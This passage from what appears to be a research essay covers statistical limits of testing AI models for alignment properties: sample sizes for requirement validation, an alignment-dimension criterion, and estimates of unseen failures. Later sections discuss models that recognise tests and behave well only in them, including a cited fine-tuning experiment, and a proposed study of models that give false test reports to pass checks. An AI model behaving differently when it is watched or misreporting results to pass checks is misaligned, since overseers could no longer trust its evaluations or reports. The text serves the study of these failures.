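For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 3,506 new requirements and k = 10, for a total of 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

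Drawing 3,506 requirements keeps the sampling error of each average within 0.025. Using ten examples per requirement adds a bias of at most 0.025. This bias arises because a model that just meets a threshold will sometimes seem to exceed it by chance, and the score has no negative values to cancel this out. Drawing more requirements would not remove the bias. Each average is therefore within 0.05 of its true value, and the difference between the two averages is within 0.1.

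An ε of 0.1 is looser than it sounds because the score squares the excess. A model whose loss is 0.3 above every threshold has an average score of only 0.09. If the losses are failure rates, such a model could fail 31% of the time on requirements that allow 1%. Detecting an excess of 0.05 on every requirement would take an ε of about 0.0025, and the same formula would then require about 5.6 million new requirements and 4.5 billion examples.

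A second estimator, called *multilevel*, tests many requirements on one example each, then tests smaller numbers of requirements on 2, 4, 8 or more examples each to estimate how far off the rough scores were. The number of examples it needs grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. But the constants in their proof are large, so at ε = 0.1 the multilevel estimator would use about four million examples. It needs fewer examples than the simple estimator only when ε is below about 0.0015.

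A developer who only wants to know whether the model passes can use a third procedure, which needs far fewer examples. The developer draws new requirements, tests the model on a few examples of each, and accepts it only if its measured loss is within the threshold for every requirement. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each (2,100 examples in total), passing shows at 95% confidence that the model's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 10% of requirements.

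This is the 3/p rule applied to requirements. With perfect measurements, 30 requirements would be enough to rule out a 10% violation rate. The procedure uses twice as many because 35 examples are only guaranteed to expose a violation of that size half the time. Strict standards still require a lot of data. Showing that no more than one requirement in a thousand exceeds its threshold by more than 0.01 takes about 6,000 requirements and 21 million examples. A good model may also fail the procedure by chance if its true loss is close to the thresholds.

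All these guarantees apply to a model that the developer stopped changing before drawing the tests. If the developer uses the failures to retrain the model, the next evaluation needs new requirements.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a way to train for many requirements, called *proxy-boosting*. It repeatedly trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements that the model violates, and then picks at random among all the trained models. The guarantee assumes that some model meets every requirement with room to spare, and that training comes close to the best result for every weighting. With 1,000 requirements and a remaining margin of 0.1, the theorem requires about 31,700 rounds of training. The guarantee covers only the training requirements, and it is an open problem how many of them a learner needs before it will meet the others.

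### When labelled answers are enough

Before testing a model, one can ask whether its training labels could have taught the property. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that sees several answers to each prompt, each labeled acceptable or not. For each new prompt, the learner has to pick an acceptable answer from a new set.

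Hanneke and colleagues' criterion is the *alignment dimension* of the list of rules that might determine which answers are acceptable. This is the largest d for which there are d pairs of answers, each pair belonging to some prompt, such that for every way of choosing one answer from each pair, some rule on the list accepts the chosen answers and rejects the others. Labels on some of these pairs give no information about the rest. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed from a finite number of labels if and only if the alignment dimension is finite.

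The alignment dimension resembles the VC dimension, but it counts only the distinctions that matter for choosing an answer. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, "I could not verify this" and a guess. Every rule on the list accepts the first, and the rules disagree in every possible way about which guesses are acceptable. The VC dimension is infinite because no finite set of labels determines which other guesses are acceptable. But the alignment dimension is zero, because a learner can always answer "I could not verify this" and so needs no labels.

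When the dimension d is finite, the number of labelled prompts needed is at most about

k² × d / ε,

ignoring constants and logarithms, where k is the number of answers per prompt and ε is the allowed error. If the original model gives an acceptable answer at least half the time and ε is 0.01, 11 answers per prompt are enough, and the bound is about 121,000 prompts for d = 10. The learner compares answers in pairs and chooses the one that wins most often.

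The theorem does not yet cover the usual preference data, in which a rater only marks one of two answers as better. Hanneke and colleagues leave that case open. The theorem also assumes that the labels are correct. If raters accept pleasant falsehoods, a learner that meets the guarantee on their labels would choose such falsehoods too. The dimension is infinite if the list contains every conceivable rule for an unlimited number of prompts, so someone would have to narrow the list before applying the criterion to honesty.

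### Missing requirements and recognised tests

The validation theorem assumes that someone can draw requirements fairly from the whole population. In practice a team would write them, and 3,506 requirements from one team may include many near-duplicates and none about reports that nobody can check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model under test.

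Some statistical methods estimate how much a sample has missed. If 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 3,000 test sessions, a standard estimate of the chance that the next session shows a new kind is 12/3,000, or 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however long testing continues. These methods can account for unseen failures only in situations that the sampling could produce.

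If a model recognises tests, its behaviour in them is not a fair sample of its behaviour in use. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only one test in a hundred can then reveal a failure, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 300 million tests instead of three million. If it recognises every test, no number of tests can rule out that failure rate.

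Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states as a theorem that if a model's behaviour can depend on signs that a test is under way, no finite set of tests can distinguish a model with the intended property from one that has it only during tests. The second model may simply have learned to behave well on inputs that look like test questions, without any intent to deceive.

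Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to behave differently when its input explicitly indicated an evaluation. The model complied perfectly when the signs were explicit, but not when the same intent was only implicit. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a model, but not how often deployed models behave this way.

Adding more benchmarks may not help. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, combining evidence from several tests cannot reveal more than that policy does. Developers could instead make tests harder to distinguish from real use, for example by replaying actual sessions, or probe the model for an internal representation of "this is a test".

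### An experiment on a single property

Huang and colleagues varied how often a task appeared, Marty and colleagues varied the competing shortcut, and Baines and colleagues varied the number of conflicting examples. Because they used different tasks, their results cannot be combined into an estimate for any one safety-relevant property. A more direct experiment would vary all of these for a single property, such as accurate reporting of test results:

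| What researchers vary | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Number of reporting examples in training | 1,000; 10,000; 100,000 |
| Share of examples where a false report would pass the check | 0%; 0.5%; 5% |
| Rule for an accurate report | Depends on the raw result; also depends on a marker that reverses its meaning in half the cases |

These settings give 18 combinations, so training each with five random seeds would produce 90 models. Researchers would control every relevant example, as in the experiments that added invented facts or tasks to pretraining data.

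Researchers would then test the models under distribution shift, with unfamiliar programming languages, new software tools and long tasks that nobody appears to be monitoring. In every test, the accurate report should differ from the one that would pass the check. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 failure-free tests per model, or 27,000 for all 90 models.

If the main obstacle is too few exposures, failures should fall steadily as the number of reporting examples grows, and should depend less on the share that breaks the shortcut. If the main obstacle is competition from the shortcut, adding examples should not help when none of them break it, and failures should depend mostly on how many do.

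If models need many more examples when the marker can reverse a result, the form of the feature matters. A small difference in the number of examples needed would suggest that the models had already learned the feature during pretraining. Researchers could also test Bushnaq's argument by training additional models on data in which raters approve some of the false reports, then comparing the effect of adding more such data with the effect of correcting the labels.

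The experiment would need models of several sizes, since small networks lose rare features that larger ones keep. It would also test for only a competing rule that the researchers had chosen, so a model that passed all 300 tests could still be following another rule that gives the same answers as accurate reporting in every test.
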